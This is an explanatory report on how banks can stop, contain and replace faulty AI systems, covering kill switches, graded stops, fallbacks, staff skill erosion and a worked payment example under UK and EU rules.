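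Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) surveyed 230 US banking professionals, from community banks to large institutions. According to American Banker, it asked in which area of AI-related risk their bank was least prepared. About 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker's headline suggests that 72% of banks lack kill switches and failure reporting, but that figure is the sum of these two answers.

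Only 34%, or 79 people, picked kill switches, and that figure doesn't show how many banks lack them. A respondent could have picked kill switches because their bank had one but never tested it. Others could have worked at banks with no switch but picked reporting as the bigger weakness. Several respondents might also work at the same bank.

When Wolters Kluwer (2026) announced the results in May, it described the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". That is a stronger claim than Duffus and May make in their own article, which stays closer to the question and calls the two subjects the areas where respondents felt least prepared.

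The FT Longitude survey of 300 banking leaders measures the gap more directly. Gibson reports that 42% of the banks lacked defined kill switches to shut off models that cross preset boundaries. This is the better figure to quote, but it depends on what each respondent understood by "defined", and the survey's sponsors sell AI to banks.

Only 19% of the same banks monitored models for drift in real time. If all of the other 58% had a defined switch, at least 39% of the banks had a switch but no real-time drift monitoring. These banks may have had other ways of noticing a failure, but some could have a good switch and learn too late that they should use it.

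### Graded stops and named owners

Suddenly stopping an AI system can cause harm. Meghji tells American Banker that taking AI offline in the middle of payments without a fallback is "its own operational incident". He recommends graded controls instead of a single stop button. A bank would slow the system down, restrict what it can do, and put a person in charge of each decision before stopping it completely.

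The faulty payment system from the earlier example shows what each stage might achieve. Suppose 60% of its payments are under £100, with an average of £40, and errors are equally common in payments of every size. Suppose also that 20 staff can each check one payment every two minutes and catch 60% of the errors.

| Stage (illustrative) | Loss per minute | Correct payments per minute |
|---|---|---|
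| No action | £80,000 | 1,600 |
| Slow the system to 500 payments a minute | £20,000 | 400 |
| Allow only payments under £100 | £3,840 | 960 |
| Have staff approve each payment | £160 | About 8 |
| Stop completely | £0 | 0 |

Here the value limit is better than the slower speed on both counts, because a minority of the payments carry most of the money. That advantage would shrink if a thief could split a large payment into small ones. Having staff approve each payment is close to a full stop for most customers, so the bank should choose which payments its staff check first.

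A bank that tries each stage of a graded response in turn may lose more while it watches the results than it would have lost by stopping at once. It should use the milder stages only when the evidence is uncertain or the service has no fallback.

A manager may still be afraid to use the switch, because thousands of people will know about her mistake if she stops payments over a false alarm, while nobody will notice if she waits and the fault proves small. Duffus and May say that a switch "exists only on paper" if management won't use it because critical work would stop as well. They want each high-risk system to have a named owner, because a committee tends to stall when speed matters.

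One person can't cover a service that runs all week. If each person works 35 hours a week, covering all 168 hours takes at least five people, before allowing for leave or illness. Each needs written authority to stop the system alone, and the bank's promise not to punish them for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary. Restarting can require two people, because a hasty restart could set off the same fault again.

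Drills would show whether these arrangements work. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, tells American Banker that a kill switch "you haven't tested in production isn't a control". He wants a rehearsed plan that covers who has authority, the trigger, the fallback, and who tells the regulator and customers. A bank could begin by cutting the AI off from 1% of payments at a quiet hour and timing how long staff take to notice, decide and stop. It could then use those times instead of guesses when calculating its exposure.

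Graded stops and named owners can't recover money already paid out. If an agent's first wrong action is an irreversible £5 million payment, even an instant switch comes too late. Chabria calls the switch the last line of defence, and the bank needs a break-point before any single action where a mistake would be unacceptable.

### Switches for a whole market

A bank's own switch can't contain a failure that many firms share. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden warned that trading agents that respond alike to the same events could make prices swing more sharply in a crisis. The Bank of England is experimenting with simulations alongside the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents might make them move as a herd. She said such work could also explore whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to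 limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she didn't announce a plan to build any.

US stock markets already have circuit breakers. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index pauses trading for everyone for 15 minutes, so nobody has to prove that a machine caused the fall. A switch aimed only at AI agents would need a reliable way to tell their orders from others, and a definition of an AI order that firms couldn't avoid by having a person click "approve".

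The kill switch would also need a trigger that can distinguish selling caused by a faulty model from selling caused by bad news. If agents are selling because a large bank really is failing, stopping them would delay a necessary price change. If agents are also doing much of the buying, removing them could leave sellers with too few buyers and make the fall worse. Simulations could test for these problems before any regulator has to try the switch with real money.

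Even a simple trigger can change how traders behave. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading when its main share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. It closed the market twice in its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it. The Chinese regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders hurry to sell before a halt traps them. AI agents that can calculate how close the index is to the limit might sell faster than people did.

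Regulators would also have to decide who may use the switch. If the UK stopped agents in London while the same agents could still trade in New York, the selling might move there. Regulators would need to agree on how to restart the agents as well, because thousands of them returning at once could repeat the original fall. They still have some time to work this out, since Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she warned that this could change quickly.

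## Keeping the service running by other means

When a bank switches off an AI step, the work that step handled keeps coming in. Indusface's *An AI Kill Switch Is Only Half the Control* quotes Rajesh Chhabra, an executive at the software company Acronis, as saying that being able to switch off an AI application "is not the same as being prepared to manage the disruption that follows". Both companies sell security products, but the distinction is sound.

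### The first minutes after a stop

Suppose an AI system approves 2,000 payments a minute and staff stop it at 10 a.m. How they should handle each payment depends on how far it had got by then.

| Where the payment is at 10 a.m. | What could go wrong | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the AI's decision | Nobody picks it up | Move it to the fallback, keeping its original arrival time |
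| Approved but still in the queue | The faulty AI approved it wrongly | Hold it and check it again by other means |
| Sent but not confirmed | The fallback sends it a second time | Ask the receiving system what happened before resending |
| Taken from one account but not added to the other | The customer is short of money | Finish or reverse the transfer |

Unconfirmed payments need the most care. If 1,000 payments are unconfirmed but 980 have arrived, resending them all would pay 980 people twice, and resending none would leave 20 people unpaid. The bank can avoid both errors by giving each payment a unique reference at the start and having the payment system refuse any second payment with the same reference. The fallback has to keep that reference, because if staff retype a payment on a manual screen that creates a new reference, the system will treat it as a new payment.

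A reference can't catch duplicates that customers create themselves. Someone whose rent payment is stuck may send it again, and both payments will go out when the queue moves. The app should therefore show the first payment as waiting and let the customer cancel it.

An agent can leave unfinished work that payment records don't show. For example, it may have told a customer that a new card was on its way, then lost access before ordering it. Staff taking over need a list of what the agent promised as well as what it did.

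### Failing open and failing closed

When a check stops working, the payment software either lets payments through unchecked (failing open) or blocks them (failing closed). If managers don't choose between the two, a programmer may do so without realising it. Suppose the software waits half a second for a fraud score and records a missing score as zero. Zero normally means "no sign of fraud", so every payment goes through.

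Both choices harm someone. Suppose a fraud model is down for four hours, during which customers send 100,000 payments, 200 of them fraudulent and worth £150 each on average. The model would have caught 160 of those (all figures are illustrative). If the bank fails open, it lets through £30,000 of fraud, £24,000 more than with the model running. If it fails closed, it stops all the fraud but delays 99,800 genuine payments, preventing about 30p of fraud for each one. Waiting four hours to repay a friend for lunch may do less than 30p of harm, but being unable to pay for a taxi home at night does much more.

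The bank can do better by treating large and small payments differently. Suppose 5,000 of the payments are above £500, and 20 of those are frauds averaging £1,050. The other 95,000 include 180 frauds averaging £50.

| Payments held | Fraud prevented | Genuine payments delayed | Fraud prevented per delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | £30,000 | 99,800 | 30p |
| Above £500 only | £21,000 | 4,980 | £4.20 |
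| £500 and below only | £9,000 | 94,820 | 9p |

Failing closed above £500 and open below it would prevent 70% of the fraud by value while delaying only 5% of genuine payments. The bank would still need exceptions. There is little reason to delay an employer's payments to the same 300 people as last month, even though the total is large. Holding even small payments to new payees might help a customer whom a fraudster tricked last week.

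The right choice also depends on how long the check is down. Criminals are unlikely to notice that a bank has failed open for ten minutes, but over two days they may find out and send many small payments. A daily cap on unchecked payments from each account would limit the damage. For some checks, the bank has no legal choice. UK sanctions law forbids a bank from making money available to people on the sanctions list, so a broken sanctions check has to fail closed.

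A silent failure can have the same effects as an outage without triggering the bank's chosen response. Shelby notes that a monitoring model that drifts will fail open or closed while still appearing to work. The fraud model that missed more fraud after the resale app became popular was, in effect, slowly failing open.

### What can take the AI's place

Failing open or closed can cover the first minutes. After that, the bank needs another way to make the decisions. The times in this table are rough and assume the bank has already prepared the fallback.

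| Fallback | Time to start | Capacity | Weakness it may share with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another supplier's model | Minutes | Full, if the supplier has room | Same cloud company, similar errors |
| An older version of the model | Minutes | Full | Same input data, same outdated assumptions |
| Fixed rules | Minutes | Full, but with more false alarms | Same input data |
| People | Hours | A small fraction | Screens and summaries that the AI produces |
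| A reduced service | Minutes | Full for what remains | The systems that still run |
| A separate recovery system | Minutes to days, depending on the design | Basic functions only | Faults copied across with the software or data |

The best fallback depends on why the AI stopped. If a supplier's update broke the model, the previous version is ideal, provided the supplier still offers it. But if customers' habits have changed, the previous version may be even worse, because its training data are older. If a fault has corrupted the input data, every automatic fallback that reads those data will go wrong too, and staff may have to work from original documents.

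Another supplier's model can take over quickly only if the bank has already connected and tested it. Shelby recommends putting a software layer between the bank's applications and the model, and avoiding features unique to one supplier, so that the bank can change suppliers without rewriting each application. The bank also has to set thresholds for the replacement model in advance, because a score of 0.9 from one model may correspond to 0.7 from another.

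Two suppliers' models can also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Test questions differ from fraud alerts, but a bank that switches models because of wrong answers should check that the second model gets those cases right.

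Fixed rules are easier to inspect and can run on the bank's own computers. Their main weakness is that they go out of date. A rule written three years ago might block every payment to a type of account that hardly existed then, so someone has to keep the rules current even though the bank hopes not to use them.

Offering a reduced service leaves the bank with fewer decisions to make. It could suspend payments to new payees, or show last night's balances with a warning that they may be out of date. This works well for most customers for a few hours, but not for someone who has to pay a new landlord that day.

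### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Most of these options are easy to write into a plan, but Shelby's central claim about them is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". If people are the fallback, the bank must have enough staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise doing it. Otherwise, Shelby calls the fallback fictional, and the bank loses the service when it loses the AI step, even if its register lists a fallback.

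The claim applies to both of Shelby's earlier examples. The bank that scrapped its payment-monitoring rules could still list "revert to rules" in its plan, but it would have no rules to revert to. If the firm with the customer-service assistant halved its contact centre, its written plan might stay the same even though fewer staff would be available to take over.

In *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, Galletti and Goldman argue that banks' plans for AI outages can look better than they are. The plans list manual reviews, fallback queues and rerouting rules. But AI often filters and ranks huge volumes of work before staff see any of it, and banks have cut back the older manual and rules-based routes. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't count how many banks have this problem. Galletti and Goldman ask boards whether their staff could run the older routes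 at full scale today, which a bank can find out only by testing them.

The RBI's June 2026 draft would have made fallbacks, such as manual intervention, substitution and back-up arrangements, part of a lender's general continuity planning. It also asked for contracts with outside model suppliers to cover continuity and exit. The draft's paragraph on continuity set no deadline for starting a fallback and didn't ask lenders to test it, so a lender could have met its wording with a fallback that Shelby would call fictional.

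Mint lists continuity among the draft's requirements, but neither Mint nor Kumari says whether December's final guidance keeps that requirement. The final guidance doesn't count most fixed-rule systems as models, so a lender could validate its AI model thoroughly but check the rules that would replace it much less strictly.

### How people lose the skill

Shelby says that manual skills can waste away but gives no data. The closest evidence to banking comes from *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), in which Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied an accounting firm whose staff had relied on software to account for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, staff struggled to do the work themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss of skill while the software was running. The study relied mainly on interviews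 at one firm, so it can't show how much skill people lose or how fast.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

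Fraud review also involves looking for rare warning signs on a screen, so the result is worrying for banks. However, the researchers did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors were still examining patients every week. Bank staff who have stopped reviewing cases altogether might lose more skill than the doctors did, although nobody appears to have measured this.

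Pilots who rely on automation seem to retain some skills better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising a failed instrument.

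If the pattern carries over, a fraud analyst might remember how to use the manual screens but be slower at the more important skill of working out which payments look suspicious. But sixteen pilots are a small sample, and airlines test their pilots regularly, while banks rarely test staff on work that AI has taken over.

### When the AI cleared 30,000 cases a day

Even skilled staff can handle only a fraction of an AI system's work. Suppose AI clears 30,000 held payments a day, and the bank has 100 people who can each clear 40 (all figures in this example are illustrative). They can clear

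100 × 40 = 4,000

which leaves 26,000 cases at the end of the first day. Clearing those alone would take the same people another six and a half days, while 30,000 more arrived every day. To keep up without any other help, the bank would need 750 people.

The bank therefore has to reduce the queue before it asks for more staff. Suppose 20,000 of the cases are small payments to payees the customer has paid before, and fixed rules can release them. If 20 of those payments are fraudulent and average £60, the rules cost the bank £1,200 a day. That leaves 10,000 cases for staff, who can clear 4,000.

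Next, the bank has to decide which cases go first, because some payments do serious harm if they are late and others hardly matter. Suppose all 10,000 cases are waiting when staff start work, and 1,000 of them, including wages and house purchases, must go within four hours. The 100 reviewers can clear those 1,000 in two hours by taking them first. If they work in order of arrival and the urgent cases are spread evenly, they will reach only about 200 of them in time.

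The bank can't use the AI's ranking to order the queue, because it has switched the AI off. It needs a rule based on facts it still has, such as the amount, the due date and whether the customer has asked for extra help. Cases should also move up the queue as they age, or new urgent cases could keep an ordinary one waiting indefinitely.

The impact tolerance determines how many people the bank needs. Suppose another 2,000 cases must go out by evening, bringing the urgent total to 3,000, and the bank treats the tolerance as the longest any other payment may wait. A payment meets a 24-hour tolerance if staff decide it on the day it arrives, and a 48-hour tolerance if they decide it by the end of the next day.

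| Tolerance | Reviewers needed if the AI returns after one day | If the AI returns after three days |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 250 | 250 |
| 48 hours | 75 | 192 |

If the AI fails for one day under the longer tolerance, staff only have to clear the 3,000 urgent cases, and the AI can deal with the rest the next morning. If it fails for three days, staff must clear all 20,000 cases from the first two days and the third day's 3,000 urgent ones by the end of the third day, which takes 192 people. The bank shouldn't lengthen its tolerance just to reduce the number of staff it needs, because the tolerance describes how much disruption customers can bear, which doesn't depend on how many people the bank employs.

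With a 24-hour tolerance, this bank is 150 reviewers short. People borrowed from other jobs will clear only 30 cases each if they lose a quarter of the day reaching their desks and getting access, so the bank will need 200 of them. They may be slower still if they are out of practice.

### Testing the fallback

A bank can find out how many cases its reviewers can handle without AI by deliberately stopping the AI step. Stopping it for every customer would be too risky the first time, so the bank could start with a randomly chosen 10% of cases on an ordinary working day. It should also assign only 10 of its 100 reviewers to those cases, because a test using all 100 would show only that the bank can cope with a small problem.

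In the example above, the test would cover 3,000 cases. Fixed rules should release 2,000, and the ten reviewers should clear 400 of the remaining 1,000. If the reviewers clear only 290, the bank's capacity is 2,900 cases a day instead of 4,000, and it needs 345 reviewers instead of 250 to meet a 24-hour tolerance. These results are invented too.

The bank should record the time between the stop and the fallback's first decision, and how many cases each person clears. It can measure errors by planting test cases and by letting the AI keep scoring in the background without affecting any payment. Staff can then review the cases where the AI and the fallback disagreed, without assuming the AI was right.

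Restarting needs as much care as stopping. First, the bank has to account for every case:

received = released by rules + approved by staff + refused + still waiting

Suppose the figures are 2,000 released, 270 approved, 20 refused and 700 waiting. They add up to 2,990, so ten of the 3,000 payments are missing. The totals can match even when a payment is lost, if the bank has sent another one twice, so software should compare the payment references one by one. The bank can then remove any of the 700 waiting payments that customers have cancelled and return the rest to the AI in small batches.

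After a real failure, the bank would also have to find and correct the wrong decisions the AI made before anyone stopped it. Indusface advises boards to confirm that their institution can do this. A test is a good time to check whether the records show which decisions the AI made.

A small test can miss problems that appear only at full scale, such as a manual screen that freezes when 250 people log in. The bank could test for this by having a full team work through copies of yesterday's cases, with no power to affect real payments. That would measure speed and errors but wouldn't show whether staff can take over the live payment system, so the bank needs the small tests too. Some tests should also be unannounced, because staff will do better if they have prepared.

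### Whether spare capacity is worth the cost

The objection to keeping extra staff is that banks automate work to stop paying people to do it. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer costs £44,000 a year, so keeping 150 extra reviewers in case the AI fails costs £6.6 million a year. If the AI fails for one day every two years, the bank pays £13.2 million to prevent 6,000 late payments, or £2,200 for each one. Most customers would prefer a late payment with a small share of that money as compensation.

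That is a good argument against keeping people idle, but the bank can instead train staff who have other jobs. If 200 of them spend one day a month reviewing real cases, at £200 a day, the cost is £480,000 a year, or £160 for each late payment prevented. In normal times, their reviews can also provide the human checks that detect silent failures. Regular practice should also slow the loss of skill.

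Borrowed staff may not be free when the bank needs them. The failure that creates the backlog will also make customers ring, so moving 200 people from the telephones to the payment queue will lengthen the wait for callers. The bank should draw staff from work that can wait a day, such as marketing or internal reporting.

Even with borrowed staff, people can't replace AI in every step. No affordable number of reviewers could check every card payment in real time, so fixed rules or another model have to check most of them. A UK bank can't use cost as a reason to exceed its impact tolerance. If it can't afford a fallback that meets the tolerance, it should reconsider whether the service ought to depend on the AI step.

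### Recovering when more than the AI has failed

Every fallback described so far depends on the bank's other systems working. Reviewers can't clear payments if an attacker has disabled the ledger or the payment system. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether key firms should have to keep completely separate systems that could take over, or be able to rebuild core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed on them. She called these "big questions" and didn't announce a requirement.

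Cyprus Mail reports that by 15 October the Bank of England was working with banks on such options, and that supervisors had been encouraging the largest banks to examine bare metal plans. Cyprus Mail uses the term for an independent system that takes over from the main one, while Breeden's speech used it for a rebuild. The difference matters when an impact tolerance is measured in hours, because a standby system can take over quickly and a rebuild takes longer. The bank has to keep a standby system running and up to date. A rebuild needs less equipment in the meantime, but the bank has to work out which of its data it can still trust.

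On 19 November, UK regulators proposed guidance that firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch without relying on backups that an attacker may have compromised (The Paypers, *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance*, 2026). The consultation runs until 26 February 2027, so the final text could change (LBC, *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow*, 2026).

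The proposal concerns cyberattacks, but it also affects how a bank should plan for its AI steps. If the recovery system sends every payment to the same outside model as the main system, it still depends on that model's supplier. If it contains a copy of a faulty model, it will repeat the fault. Simple fixed rules would often work better, because the bank can rebuild them quickly and check them by reading them.

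Breeden also asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as in "Power Banking", a programme Ukrainian banks launched in 2022 to keep a joint network of branches open during power cuts. A UK version for a failed payment service would raise harder problems. The second bank would need to know the first bank's customers and their balances. Its fraud model would have no history of those customers' habits, so it might block many genuine payments or let too much fraud through. The two banks would also have to agree in advance who pays for the mistakes.

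The plan would fail if both banks lost the same supplier. The Bank of England said in November that recent outages in Microsoft's and Google's cloud services showed why financial firms should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test. The Bank of England is also preparing an exercise on how the authorities would coordinate their response to several cyber incidents at once. A bank that plans to rely on another bank's help needs that kind of exercise, because it can't learn from an internal test whether the other bank would have capacity to spare.

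## Worked example: a payment from instruction to settlement

An outgoing payment from a current account is a good test of the whole method because some steps take milliseconds, others take hours, and the money finally leaves the bank for good. Suppose a UK bank sends everyday payments through Faster Payments, the UK's instant payment system, and its largest ones through CHAPS, the high-value system. Its sister bank in Ireland sends instant payments in euros.

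Under the UK bank's impact tolerance, no genuine payment may wait more than four hours, and no more than 5,000 a day may wait more than one hour. All figures for the two banks are illustrative.

### When a payment becomes final

The last break-point has to come before the payment is final. In Faster Payments, the receiving bank accepts or rejects each payment. *Pay.UKs work on Certainty of Fate to support A2A retail transactions* (2025), from the system's operator, looked at 21 months of single immediate payments. Every payment got an irrevocable answer within the guideline maximum of 10–15 seconds, and only 0.2% were rejected.

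CHAPS payments are irrevocable too, according to the Bank of England's *Payment and settlement*. According to the payments company GoCardless (2022), Faster Payments has a limit of £1 million per payment, though each bank can set a lower one, and CHAPS handles larger sums.

After that, the bank can only ask for the money back. Under the *FPS Reimbursement Rules*, the original payment remains final even when banks refund the victim of a scam.

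Customers usually lose the ability to stop a payment before their bank does. The EU has agreed a new Payment Services Regulation. In the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), a customer generally can't withdraw an order once the bank has received it, but the bank can still refuse it. This text isn't law yet. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament had provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and most provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

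### How long the bank has

Faster Payments takes seconds, but UK law allows the bank longer. Under regulation 86 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), the money must normally reach the receiving bank by the end of the next business day.

Since 30 October 2024, a bank has also been able to delay a payment it suspects, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). By the end of the next business day after receiving the order, it must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It can then delay the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order, but only for as long as it needs to contact the customer or another relevant person. If there are no bank holidays, the deadline for an order placed on a Monday moves from Tuesday to Friday at the latest. The bank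 must normally tell the customer about the delay and its reasons by the end of Tuesday.

The Irish bank has much less time. Under the Instant Payments Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), the money must be available to the recipient within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. Those ten seconds cover both banks' work. If no confirmation arrives in time, the payer's bank must immediately restore the customer's account. Banks in the euro area have had to let customers send instant payments since 9 October 2025.

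The regulation also moves screening against EU asset-freeze lists out of the payment itself. Banks used to check the payer and payee of each transfer, which flagged many innocent people, and banks rejected those payments because nobody could investigate them within seconds. Banks must now check their own customers against the lists at least once a day, and immediately after any change. Neither bank may repeat that check during an instant payment, but checks for other kinds of sanctions and for money laundering can continue.

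This gives staff time to investigate a possible match, but it makes each bank depend on the other's screening. If the recipient's bank fails to load a new list, the payer's bank won't catch the mistake.

### The map and its assignments

The first table covers what AI might do at each step, and who should decide. The assignments apply the seven questions from earlier.

| Step | AI use considered | Reversibility | Time available | Assignment and reason |
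|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer instruction | Warning of a likely scam | Full until the customer authorises the payment | Minutes | AI advises and the customer decides, because only they know whom they mean to pay |
| Identity check | Scoring the login and device | Access is easy to withdraw, but money sent is not | Seconds | AI acts within limits, because doubtful logins can face another check |
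| Sanctions screening | Ranking possible name matches | None once the money is final | UK: to the next business day; EU instant: outside the payment | AI advises and a person decides, because a wrong release may break the law |
| Fraud score | Releasing, holding or refusing a payment | A hold is reversible; a release needs the other bank's help | Less than a second | AI acts within limits, because no person is fast enough |
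| Approval of exceptions | Summarising the evidence | A refusal is reversible; a release is not | UK: hours or days; EU instant: seconds | AI advises and a person decides in the UK, because staff can ring the customer |
| Ledger entry | Choosing which accounts to change | The bank can correct its own entries | Milliseconds | The bank keeps AI out, because ordinary software does exact sums |
| Release to the payment system | Looking for altered details in large payments | Only with the other bank's help | UK: hours for large payments | AI advises and two people decide above £100,000, because one error could be ruinous |
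| Reconciliation | Matching records and repairing failed payments | A match is reversible; a resent payment is not | Hours | AI acts within limits, because a recorded refusal makes some repairs safe |
| Customer queries | Telling customers where a payment is | The bank can correct an answer unless the customer has acted on it | Minutes | AI acts alone, because it can only read records |

The second table gives the controls.

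| Step | Break-point | Kill switch | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer instruction | Check of the payee's name before authorisation | Turns off AI warnings | Fixed warnings |
| Identity check | Extra proof for doubtful logins | Disconnects the login model | Codes and security questions |
| Sanctions screening | No release while a match is unresolved | Turns off the ranking, never the list check | Staff take matches by due time |
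| Fraud score | Rules decide if no score arrives in 0.3 seconds | Disconnects the fraud model | Fixed rules on the bank's own computers |
| Approval of exceptions | No release without a recorded reason | Turns off AI summaries | Staff read the original records |
| Ledger entry | Debits must equal credits | Freezes new entries | Separate recovery ledger |
| Release to the payment system | Two approvals tied to the amount and account | Freezes the outgoing queue | Trained staff enter urgent payments |
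| Reconciliation | Fixed check for a recorded refusal | Removes the agent's power to resend | Staff repair urgent payments first |
| Customer queries | Read-only access | Turns off the assistant | Status page and telephone staff |

The law provides some of these break-points. The Irish bank must check the payee's name before the customer authorises a transfer, but the customer can go ahead despite a mismatch. Customers can also cap their instant payments, but a fraudster on the phone could talk them into raising the cap. According to Finologee, a software supplier to banks, the agreed EU text would by default impose a four-hour delay on any increase requested remotely.

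### The fraud score on an instant payment

A customer could lose their savings if a payment is wrongly released, or lose a flat if it is wrongly refused. Either loss is serious enough to justify a human decision, but at the Irish bank nobody could read a case before the deadline, so the AI has to decide within limits. The UK bank has more time, so the same model can hold the payment there while a reviewer rings the customer.

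The agreed EU text would make both errors more serious for a bank. A bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud would have to suspend the payment. If it let the payment through, it would bear the customer's loss unless the customer had acted fraudulently. But an unusual payment wouldn't be enough by itself to justify suspicion, so a bank couldn't refuse a payment based only on a model that measures how far it departs from the customer's habits. The bank would also need other grounds, such as evidence that earlier victims had paid the same account.

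The bank would also have to give specific reasons for a refusal, within ten seconds for an instant payment. A customer can't understand or challenge a score of 0.93, so the bank would have to prepare an explanation for each pattern its model detects and test that the right one appears.

In 2025, the presidency of the Council of the European Union proposed in a negotiating paper that only the first decision to suspend a payment should be automatic, with further assessment before the final decision. This works for an ordinary transfer, where the bank has time to contact the customer. For instant payments, the agreed text removes the duty to contact the customer first, and the ten-second limit leaves no time for a person to assess the case, so in practice software will make both decisions. When the Irish bank refuses an instant payment, it should therefore offer the customer an ordinary transfer,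 which staff would have time to review.

Failing open would also become more expensive, because a bank that didn't monitor a payment before sending it would be liable for the customer's loss. The text requires monitoring to consider factors such as the amount, known fraud scenarios and signs of malware, but doesn't require AI. Fixed rules could probably meet the requirement if they covered all the listed factors, so the bank should check its rules against the requirement before it needs them.

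The receiving bank has one more chance to stop a fraud. Under the agreed text, it could return the money if it had justified reasons to suspect fraud, and would have to if the evidence were "clear and incontrovertible". The payer's bank shouldn't loosen its own limits in the hope that the receiving bank will catch the fraud, because the receiving bank sees different data and has to act within the same ten seconds.

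### Releasing a large payment

Speed matters less for a large payment, and a single mistake matters more. The UK bank sends 300 payments above £100,000 a day. If two people each spend 15 minutes on every one, the work takes 150 hours a day and requires 24 people with 6.5 productive hours each. The bank can afford this when one wrong payment could cost more than their combined annual salaries.

AI can still help with approval by spotting small changes. For example, a model could compare an invoice with 50 earlier ones and flag a change in the supplier's account number. To keep the two checks independent, the bank should show this result only to the first approver. The second approver should work from the customer's original instruction and, if the payee is new, call the customer on a number already on file.

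The threshold also has to apply to each customer's daily total, or a thief could split £900,000 into ten payments of £90,000. The software should require two approvals for any payment that takes that total above £100,000.

Delay can also do great harm. A family may lose a house if their payment misses the completion time. Staff should therefore start checking when the order arrives, even if the payment isn't due for another week, and they should check a new payee's details first. They can then usually finish in time. But if they find strong signs of fraud at the last minute, they should still hold the payment, because a late house purchase is often easier to put right than the loss of £400,000.

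The bank's own freeze on outgoing payments also protects its access to CHAPS. The Bank of England's *CHAPS Reference Manual* allows the central bank to suspend a participant immediately if the participant's circumstances threaten the system's security or integrity. A bank that couldn't stop its faulty software might therefore lose the ability to send any CHAPS payments, including correct ones.

### Repairing failed payments

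The UK bank sends 330,000 payments between 09:00 and 17:00 on a payday. At Pay.UK's rate of 0.2%, receiving banks would refuse 660 of them. An agent could read the reasons for refusal, look up the accounts and send the payments again, but the risk of doing so varies widely from one payment to another.

Suppose 400 payments failed for a temporary reason and need no changes. The receiving bank has refused them, so resending them can't pay anyone twice, provided each refusal leads to only one new attempt. The agent can propose resending them, and software with fixed rules can release them after checking that the refusal exists and that the amount and account haven't changed.

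Another 200 payments have wrong account details. An agent that guesses the right account 98% of the time would send four of them to the wrong accounts. The receiving banks would accept those four payments, so the records would show them as successful repairs. The agent should only suggest a correction, and the customer should confirm it after a new name check. The agreed EU text generally treats a payment as correct if it goes to the account number in the order, but a bank whose agent had changed that number would have a weak claim to this protection.

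Staff need to investigate the remaining 60. If each customer confirmation and each investigation takes ten minutes of staff time, the 260 cases need about 43 hours, or seven people. The 400 simple repairs would have needed about ten more people. Fixed software might handle many of those repairs without an agent if the refusal codes are clear. The bank should try that first and use the agent only for repairs that require interpretation.

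If a payment has no recorded answer, the agent must not resend it until the payment system or the other bank has confirmed what happened, just as after a sudden stop. This applies even when an EU bank has restored the customer's account after ten seconds, because the recipient may still have received the money.

### A bad update on payday

At 09:00 on a payday, the UK bank is sending 1,000 payments a minute when its fraud model's supplier installs an update. The model starts blocking one payment in five. It normally holds 0.4% of payments, or 240 an hour, and 16 reviewers can just keep up by spending four minutes on each.

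At 09:02 an alarm goes off because more than 2% of payments have been held in each of the last two minutes. To find out whether this is a fault or a wave of fraud, the manager on duty runs 200 old, genuine payments through the model, which blocks 41. The fixed rules, running in the background, would have held only 1% of the morning's live payments. At 09:15 she disconnects the model, using her written authority to act alone, and the fixed rules take over. The rest of the payment service keeps running.

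By then, the model has scored 15,000 payments and blocked 3,000, of which reviewers have cleared 60. By 09:30, software has released another 2,640 in small batches, because they pass every rule and go to payees the customers have paid before. That leaves 300 for staff.

The rules hold 1% of new payments, or 600 an hour until noon and 300 an hour after that, when traffic halves. At 10:15, the 16 reviewers get help from 32 borrowed staff, who work at three-quarters of the usual speed. Together they can clear 600 cases an hour.

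| Period | New cases for staff | Cases cleared | Waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left from before 09:15 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 09:15–10:15 | 600 | 240 | 660 |
| 10:15–12:00 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 660 |
| 12:00–14:12 | 660 | 1,320 | 0 |

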